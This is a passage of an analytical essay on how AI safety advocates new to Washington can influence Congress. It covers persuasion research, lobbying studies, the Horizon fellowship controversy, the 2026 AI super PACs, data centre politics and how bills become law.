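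In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues tested only beliefs. They asked each official how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and they moved further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. Other economists, including Vivalt and Coville, had already studied how policy professionals respond to research, but the Brazilian work also measured what governments did. Its results suggest that politicians are often willing to change their minds, and that newcomers should worry at least as much about whether the people they persuade can act as about persuading them.

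Legislators also respond to information about their own voters. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished, even though the survey didn't change the merits of the proposals. Legislators ask what their constituents want on every bill, and newcomers who bring only technical evidence leave that question unanswered.

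A convinced legislator may then bring others along. In the state where Zelizer briefed members on veterans' bills, he also studied legislators who had missed a briefing but shared an office suite with someone who had received one. Across two years of data, having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as being briefed directly. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, perhaps because members ask for advice when they have to vote. Zelizer (2019) concludes in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that legislators decide in groups. Two earlier experimental studies found little or no influence between office neighbours or like-minded colleagues, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

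The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes a similar finding by another researcher. When a legislator joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, presumably because they thought the legislator now knew more than they did. A newcomer with one good technical argument and time for one meeting may therefore do best to meet a sympathetic member of the committee of jurisdiction, whose colleagues will follow without hearing the argument.

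## What do relationships and reputation do, and how do newcomers damage them?

Legislators often follow a colleague who seems to know more about a subject than they do. Their staff similarly rely on knowledgeable outsiders, but many staffers don't know enough of these people. Travis Moore, who spent six years as an aide to a Democratic House member, recalls in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that he was "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up" and that experts were hard to find. He later founded TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices.

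AI has added to the strain. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says staff often tell him that their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. An aide in that position will probably get more help from one expert they can call than from reading many papers.

### What an office gets from people it trusts

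The most obvious benefit of relationships is speed. An aide preparing a member for tomorrow's hearing can text someone they know to ask whether a company's claim is true. If the aide has to find a stranger to ask, the answer may not come until after the hearing.

A trusted outsider can also warn an office about opposition. Green-Lowe reports that one of the most common questions in CAIP's meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" CAIP kept in touch with the recording industry, open-source developers and AI ethics advocates partly so its staff could answer accurately. An office that learns of an objection while drafting a bill can change the text before the markup, the committee meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it. If the office first hears the objection at the markup, its member may look unprepared in front of colleagues.

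Staff also need people to be discreet, so they will share an unfinished bill only with someone they trust not to forward it or boast about having seen it. This is why Green-Lowe would not name the three offices that accepted CAIP's edits, even though the names would have helped him raise money.

Accuracy is the hardest quality for staff to judge. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing."

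Companies do much of the explaining instead. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in 2024 that industry lobbyists got plenty of time with lawmakers and staff by bringing slides and briefing papers. Many of these lobbyists know their subject well, but their employers have a stake in what lawmakers decide. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but earns its revenue from the chip sales that Congress may restrict.

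A staffer often can't check a claim, and the people who can may have reasons to slant what they say, so it makes sense to judge a source by its record. Suppose an aide thinks a new advocate is equally likely to be careful, with 95% of claims correct, or careless, with 70% correct. The chance that the advocate's first claim is wrong is 17.5%. The aide later checks ten claims and finds them all correct. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the advocate is now about 95% likely to be careful, and the chance that the next claim is wrong falls to 6%. If one of the ten had been wrong, that chance would be 12%, so a single mistake would erase about half of the advocate's gain.

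The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why staff may prefer a familiar lobbyist to a better-informed stranger. The method can also fail, because a lobbyist can be right about ten small matters and mislead the office on the one that affects a client's profits. Newcomers have a particular problem because their most important claims are about future AI systems, and nobody can check those claims in time for them to build a record. They have to earn trust on smaller questions, such as what a bill's definition covers or which companies already do what it requires.

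### How newcomers lose trust

García Martínez gives the most specific account of newcomers' bad manners and habits. Her evidence comes from Britain, and she says she had to learn to avoid several of these errors herself.

One was rushing to the pitch. She and a colleague were sitting down late with an MP, who offered to fetch coffee. She saw the queue and declined, but her colleague accepted, and she spent the next five minutes with the MP's staffer, wishing her colleague had declined too. He told her afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want to sell something and leave, and she now accepts the coffee.

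She also warns against changing the message to suit the audience. She had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to need quite different meetings, but found that a background in computer science or a child working in technology often mattered more than party. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." If an advocate tells one party that a bill will restrain big companies and tells the other that it will hardly affect them, the contradiction will come out when the two compare notes, and Zelizer's research on legislators who share an office suite suggests that legislators do talk to each other.

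She also lists sounding surer than the evidence allows as a mistake. People try to influence MPs all day, so confidence doesn't stand out, and she thinks careful speech makes a better impression. It is also safer. If an advocate promises that a model will gain some ability within a year and it doesn't, the staffer will remember a false claim, whereas if the advocate had said "probably", the staffer might remember a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

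Some newcomers explain the danger well but don't say what they want the politician to do. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier, because a politician who hears only about an enormous problem may feel helpless or decide that the meeting isn't relevant to their job.

Failing to follow up can waste a good meeting. Orpheus estimated that staffers have about 100 items on their priority lists, so a reminder can help. One pseudonymous commenter replied that plenty of people are reminding the same staffers about the other items. That is a fair point, and it suggests that a second email should contain something useful, such as the answer to a question the staffer asked.

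García Martínez added advice about dress only after a reader told her she should have recommended a suit. She also recalls a visitor whose meeting started late because a security guard had found a can of chickpeas in his bag. She didn't ask the staffer who was watching, but she is sure the visitor became "the chickpea guy" to them. Another reader, who hadn't asked the staffer either, thought this might be an advantage, since the staffer would remember him better than 20 other visitors that week.

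A pseudonymous commenter who says they were among the first people to try AI policy work in Washington, in 2018, gives a harsher account. They blame their failure on being one of many "socially-inept" people there, and advise others to visit and let people in Washington judge them before they move. García Martínez is more encouraging. Several of her colleagues have technical backgrounds, and she thinks they brief lawmakers very well. The two accounts are compatible, since ControlAI presumably chose people who were good at briefing.

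None of these practitioners can say how much harm a particular error does, because offices rarely tell visitors what went wrong. But if staff value outsiders mainly for reliable information, then misleading an aide should do far more harm than wearing the wrong jacket, which is easy to fix.

### The row over congressional fellows

Newcomers also inherit a reputation from people they have never met. An aide who knows nothing about a visitor may know something about the visitor's funder or movement, and will probably judge the visitor by that at first.

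In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

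Critics objected to both the policy ideas and the funding arrangement. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests, and described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress." David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide who was behind the programme.

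Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to specific offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations also fund congressional fellows. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

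These replies were incomplete. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it didn't expect them to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

The claim that the fellows served the AI industry was weaker. It relied on connections such as Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Levine said the grant bought no equity, and Moskovitz promised to give any Anthropic profits to philanthropy. Nobody showed that a fellow had changed a bill to help a company. But Stretton's broader objection was that a funder with strong views about AI law was paying for people who might help write it, which would be a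 fair concern even if the funder's motives were excellent.

The same article shows how discretion can backfire. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had emailed a licensing proposal to contacts at a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. Such a request is ordinary for a draft, but it looked like secrecy in an article about hidden influence. Within days, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington," although Politico had found many of the placements listed on Horizon's own website.

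That December, Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose programme had brought Booth and Wagstaff to the Senate. Heinrich and Rounds had taken AI fellows from that programme as well as from Horizon, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). The offices evidently wanted technical help and were not very concerned about who paid for it.

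### What the controversy changed

The reporting doesn't seem to have shut Horizon out of Congress. In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the programme, says that every fellow who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

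But the funder's name continued to attract suspicion. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also said that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and the article offered no evidence that the fellow had. The article repeated Stretton's 2023 complaint about the AI industry's influence, but that complaint fits this case badly because the bill would restrict Nvidia's sales.

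Green-Lowe had claimed earlier in 2025 that CAIP's work with journalists helped shift coverage of AI safety advocates from their funding to their proposals. The Examiner's article suggests that any such shift was incomplete.

By September 2026, the hostility had reached the top of the executive branch. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks by Trump administration officials. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and its under secretary for research called the movement's ideology "dangerous." Even newcomers who have never identified as effective altruists may now have to address the association in Republican offices.

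Better manners would probably not have prevented the attacks on effective altruism. The administration opposes AI regulation, and Nolan and Forlini suggest that attacking the movement is a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The attacks may not be persuading the public. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Officials' social media posts are also weak evidence of how a legislative assistant will treat a visitor who has been helpful for two years.

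### What became of CAIP

When Green-Lowe appealed for money in 2025, he warned that closing CAIP would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. By the middle of the year, CAIP had shut down for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

The timing was poor because CAIP had been following up on its fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and Congress was still working on the defence bill that autumn. CAIP had also planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the same season. Offices that had invited the proposals no longer had anyone at CAIP to call about them.

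In a later retrospective, a former CAIP employee wrote "we don't really know" about whether the work had made a difference. The employee thought CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and that disagreements over direction had contributed to two founding members leaving early. The employee also blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. One of the employee's last tasks was to compile CAIP's internal documents for any group that wanted to succeed it.

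Even with a record of names and what each office cared about, a stranger can't count on a staffer returning their call. In one hopeful example from the retrospective, Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at an event where students demonstrated AI risks for CAIP, and he later attended other AI safety events. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the rest of CAIP's contacts. Its three experienced lobbyists had worked in Washington before joining, so they presumably kept many of their own contacts. Green-Lowe's warning about harm to later advocates is plausible, but nobody has shown that the harm occurred.

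### What a connection is worth to a lobbyist

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's connections from the value of their knowledge. It examines how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. These lobbyists lost a connection but still knew as much about tax law or Senate procedure, so their revenue should barely have changed if clients were paying only for knowledge.

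Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had more powerful committee assignments. In an early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no sign that revenue was already falling at that rate beforehand. They also found a sharp drop in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. These findings make it less likely that lobbyists lost business simply because they were winding down alongside an ageing boss. In a 2010 column, the researchers gave a slightly lower estimate of 20%, or $177,000 a year.

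Victoria Houed likewise told Roll Call that, as a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office, she learned that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority all mattered more than good ideas. For a newcomer, one friendly aide to a senator on the relevant committee is therefore probably as useful as several friendly aides elsewhere.

Still, the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, some of which may have come from their other connections and some from their expertise. Someone who has worked for a senator can also predict what that senator will accept. Part of the lost revenue may have paid for those predictions, which are worthless once the senator leaves.

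In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi tested connections against expertise more directly. They used the reports that lobbyists file with the Senate, which name the lobbying firm and its client (UBC News, *Connections trump expertise for U.S. federal lobbyists, study suggests*, 2011). The researchers looked at what lobbyists do when a politician they know changes committees. If a senator moves from a health committee to a banking committee, a lobbyist who sells health expertise should keep working on health, while one who sells access to that senator should take up banking.

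The researchers found that lobbyists tended to follow the politician. They also found a group of experts to whom even politicians of the opposite party listened, so expertise had some value, but connections earned a more consistent premium. In their 2011 version, Bertrand and colleagues identified connections through campaign donations, which makes the result harder to apply to newcomers. A donation may show that a lobbyist has bought access, which is rather different from the relationship a newcomer builds by answering an aide's questions for a year.

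A later study, *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020), examined former congressional officials who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when these officials arrived.

Together, these studies are good evidence that clients will pay for connections. They measure revenue and the subjects lobbyists work on, but neither measures whether a bill changed. Clients might overpay for a well-connected lobbyist who gets them only a pleasant meeting. The former intern in Camp and colleagues' experiment had little trouble getting meetings but seems to have persuaded almost nobody.

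## How much do constituents, organised interests and campaign money count?

A legislator who likes a visitor and trusts their facts may still do nothing, because helping would win no votes at home. Members of Congress tend to sort issues by how many constituents care and which organised groups will notice what the member does. Newcomers usually come prepared to explain how much harm a problem could do worldwide, rather than how many constituents care about it or which groups are watching.

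### Why a risk to everyone has no constituency

If a bill would make a global AI disaster slightly less likely, a congresswoman's own voters would receive roughly one 435th of the benefit to Americans, because the 435 House districts have similar populations. But if the bill angers a large employer in her district, she alone faces the political damage. Her voters would be just as safe if other members passed the bill without her help. And if the bill prevents a disaster, she will have little to show voters when she campaigns, because they won't see what it prevented.

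Organised groups can change how representatives weigh an issue. A union knows who its members are, tells them how their representative voted and will still be there at the next election. But an AI catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, so people in any particular town or trade don't see it as their own problem.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are very different because each one is in a particular place. In PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, local critics complain of noise, falling property values and rising utility bills. One woman in New Jersey tells officials to end a project, resign or face legal action. These residents live in the same county, know whom to blame and can attend the same meeting.

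Workers have unions and trade groups to speak for them. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026) published a survey of 1,800 voters in which 69% said they were concerned that AI could hurt manufacturing jobs. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement of concern, which probably raised the figure, but a member of Congress with a factory in the district would still take notice. Parents and established campaign groups speak up for child safety, and those groups helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

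The AI safety community has money and conviction, but few of its members live in any one district, so they can help pay for a candidate's advertisements but supply few votes. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. By February, three-quarters of his campaign donations had come from outside the state, in large part from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

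### What offices hear from home

Offices learn a good deal about their voters from the people who get in touch. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used interviews and a survey of congressional staff to study how offices handle this contact. Offices record the correspondence, but they also seek out stakeholders' opinions. An organised group may therefore get a call before the member decides, while a voter who belongs to no group has to contact the office first.

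In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices, congressional staff have rated constituents' visits and personal messages as more influential than form emails. This is plausible, because a form email takes only a click to send, whereas someone who travels to a district office will probably remember how the member voted.

These answers reflect how much influence staff report, which may differ from actual influence. Staff would find it awkward to say that a constituent's visit makes no difference, and they may not know what changed a member's mind. People who visit also tend to care more than people who don't, so a member who gives way may be responding to strong feeling in the district that would have reached the office anyway. To measure the effect of visits, researchers would have to arrange them for a random group of offices and compare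 those members' votes with the votes of the rest.

Staff can also misjudge the voters who never call. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional staff in 2016. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices estimated how many of their constituents supported each of five proposals, including a repeal of the Affordable Care Act. Their estimates were systematically wrong. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. The researchers also found egocentric bias, a tendency to assume that other people share one's own views.

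The link with interest groups doesn't prove that lobbyists caused the errors. A conservative staffer might prefer to talk to conservative groups and also overestimate how conservative the district is. The survey is also ten years old, and none of the five proposals was about AI. Still, it gives newcomers a reason to be sceptical when a staffer says that nobody, or everybody, in the district cares about AI.

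Accurate information can correct such mistakes, as it did when Butler and Nickerson gave New Mexico legislators polls of their own districts. The effect might be smaller in Congress, where members have more staff and party leaders press them harder. Advocates should not rely on Coppock's later estimate that the true effect was nearly twice as large, which allowed for legislators sharing the results with colleagues. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reported that a coding error had made some of his published results incorrect.

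A newcomer could apply the finding by bringing a poll from the member's own district. It would be more useful than a national poll, provided the questions are fair and the office trusts whoever paid for it.

### What donors get

Political scientists have found it hard to measure what campaign donations achieve, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

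This is strong evidence that donors get better access, since the offices received otherwise similar requests. It doesn't show that the donors changed any votes.

Access may be more valuable to people who want to stop a bill than to people who want to pass one. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that this makes a determined opponent's job easier than a supporter's. One friendly committee chair can be enough to block a proposal, while its advocates may need the support of dozens of other members.

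### The AI super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model the crypto industry developed in 2024. Its super PAC built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and supported allies in both parties. The threat can work even without much spending, because a member who sees a colleague under attack may avoid the subject.

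Two super PAC networks focused on AI competed in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

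NDTV Profit says Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million itself. A tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covered just House and Senate seats. These sums are all much smaller than the $166 million that the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent, or the more than $445 million from Elon Musk.

The networks concentrated on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that Leading the Future thought money went further there, because it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI policy. Both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. These were some of the main races:

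| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1m against Alex Bores, about $15m for him | Bores came second to Micah Lasher | Stan |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) | Stan |
| North Carolina, House Democratic primary | More than $1.6m for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won | Miller and colleagues |
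| Florida, governor | More than $2m for Byron Donalds (R) | Donalds won | NDTV Profit |
| California, House | $3m to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won | UA.News, NDTV Profit |

Both sides claimed success. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled, as did 10 of Public First's 17. We can infer very little from these numbers about either network's power over voters. Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. That may have been a sensible way to buy goodwill, but goodwill doesn't guarantee agreement on policy. Donalds, for example, came out in favour of state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose.

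Both networks treated the Bores race as a test. In February, Transformer predicted that his defeat would make other Democrats more afraid of AI regulation. He lost even though Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one, so money alone didn't decide the race. The winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected the cause.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future by mobilising AI safety advocates, and NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Super PACs need donors who can tolerate bad publicity, which may be hard for an executive whose staff can easily find work at a rival company.

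### Who paid for Public First

Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action, which sits at the centre of the Public First network, do not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Its only publicly known donor at the time was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors unknown to the public.

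The arrangement is legal and fairly common. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer it "seems pretty standard." The criticism still has force, because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future disclosed all of its own donors, but it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Brockman's donations let OpenAI say that it was staying out of the election.

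Anthropic's condition also restricts less than it appears to, because if its $20 million pays for the nonprofit's research and issue advertising, other donors' money can go to the super PACs. Newcomers have a practical reason to care about disclosure. The 2023 row over congressional fellows started with a funder whose role had always been public, and an office will find secret donors harder to defend.

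### What voters said about data centres and AI

Public opinion turned against data centres within a year. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public about evenly split on them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News reports that opposition had reached 61% by the summer of 2026, up from 49% earlier in the year.

On election day, voters in dozens of places decided on bans, moratoriums and zoning limits for data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 such measures and reported that the side opposing data centres won all but two, while Stan says it lost one. These votes are the year's clearest evidence because people were deciding only about data centres.

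It is much harder to say how data centres affected votes for candidates. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet in NBC's October poll, only 3% had named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.

The two results are compatible, because the exit poll asked about data centres directly while the October poll made people choose a single issue. As Reason argues, a voter who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill might well have answered "cost of living" in October. That is plausible, but a voter angry about prices would probably have voted against the president's party even if nobody had built a data centre nearby.

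In CBS News' exit polls, most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they mostly voted for Republicans anyway (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). A legislator can safely ignore an opinion that most of the district holds if it won't lose them votes.

The candidates' results are also inconclusive. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Democrats were winning all over the country, and Reason notes that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That may be because their opponents had also turned against data centres, or because Democrats in difficult seats were more likely to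 campaign on the issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of publication were boosters. The figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

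In Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress, party predicted a member's stance on data centres, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Replacing many Republicans with Democrats should therefore change Congress's position on data centres much more than its position on AI safety.

### Concern about AI and concern about catastrophe

Americans are worried about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

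Neither question separates fear of a catastrophe from fear of losing a job, paying more for electricity or finding a child attached to a chatbot, any of which might lead someone to think AI is moving too fast. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fears about jobs and energy prices, and for the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs." He didn't list extinction, although his organisation has good reason to look for that fear among voters.

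When pollsters do ask about extinction from AI, as Politico's did, many people agree that the risk is real, but few consider any AI issue their top concern. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 3% called it the second biggest, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living.

Representative Bill Foster, however, said that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, when he talked to voters at home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He said this in September, after several alarming cyber incidents, so concern may have grown since June. Foster was also arguing for a select committee on AI, and voters who know his interests may be more likely to raise the subject with him.

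A newcomer who tells an office that public dislike of data centres shows support for strict rules on frontier AI is overstating the case. A member can satisfy angry residents by stopping construction in their county, and the company can then build in another county and train the same model there. Whether newcomers should start with these familiar worries when they explain the larger risk is a separate question about messaging.

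### Does public opinion change legislation?

Public opinion can move politicians, though newcomers who discover how much depends on committees and lobbyists sometimes conclude that it hardly matters. The politics of data centres in 2026 are an example. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, an advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system in response. Although Abbott did less than he promised, public pressure had moved him a long way in about a year.

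Together with the New Mexico experiment, this suggests that public opinion has the most influence when voters care strongly, legislators know it, and voters can blame someone for a specific decision. Data centre permits meet all three conditions. A requirement to test frontier models for dangerous abilities barely meets the first, since most voters have never heard of it.

In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill that no district had demanded. LaCasse reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. A dramatic event and a credible witness can evidently get senators to negotiate without pressure from an organised constituency, although that doesn't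 mean they will pass anything.

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even a united Democratic party will need four Republican votes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against Foster's select committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

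## How does an AI provision become federal law?

Committee leaders guard their jurisdictions closely because most bills die in committee. From January 2025 to the end of August 2026, members of Congress introduced 15,983 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law. Only 105 of them did, or about 0.7%. These totals combine the 2025 figures in the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) with the figures for the next eight months in its *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

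The share of bills that become law will probably rise, since Congress tends to pass many bills in its last weeks. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* listed 140 completed measures by early November 2026, compared with 275 in the whole previous Congress. One career guide for effective altruists puts the share at around 10% or less, which is true, but the actual figure is much lower than 10%.

The official figures also show where bills stop. This table leaves out joint resolutions and runs to 31 August 2026.

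| Stage | House bills | Senate bills | Share of all bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10,191 | 5,366 | 100% |
| Cleared committee in its own chamber | 691 | 354 | 6.7% |
| Passed its own chamber | 666 | 186 | 5.5% |
| Passed the other chamber as well | 54 | 39 | 0.6% |

About 93% of bills never cleared a committee, though some bills skip that stage. Most of the bills that advanced then stalled in the other chamber. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026. The KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots that children use, passed the House in June. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), neither had gone further by early August.

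The law firm Steptoe listed only one AI bill as enacted since January 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The number of AI bills introduced depends on what counts as one. Wagstaff presented a search of Congress's website that returned 351 bills, but her slide doesn't include the search terms. One law out of 351 bills would be a success rate of 0.3%, though the two lists probably cover different things.

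Counting bills also misses AI provisions in laws about other subjects. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws from the 2025 session, which fill 2,008 pages. The annual defence bill takes up 1,259 pages and a single budget law another 330, so two laws contain 79% of the text. Another 22 laws each only cancelled one agency rule. A newcomer who follows only stand-alone AI bills will miss most of what Congress enacts.

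### Drafting, introduction and referral

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a newcomer with a finished draft still needs a member's office to adopt it. The office usually takes the draft to its chamber's Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys turn policy ideas into legal text. They don't decide policy, but they may ask difficult questions, such as which companies the bill covers and which agency will enforce it. The sponsor can drop the idea at any point.

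Introducing the bill is the easy part. In the House, staff can submit it electronically or drop it into a wooden box called the hopper, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The sponsor doesn't need the support of a chair, a party leader or even a second member.

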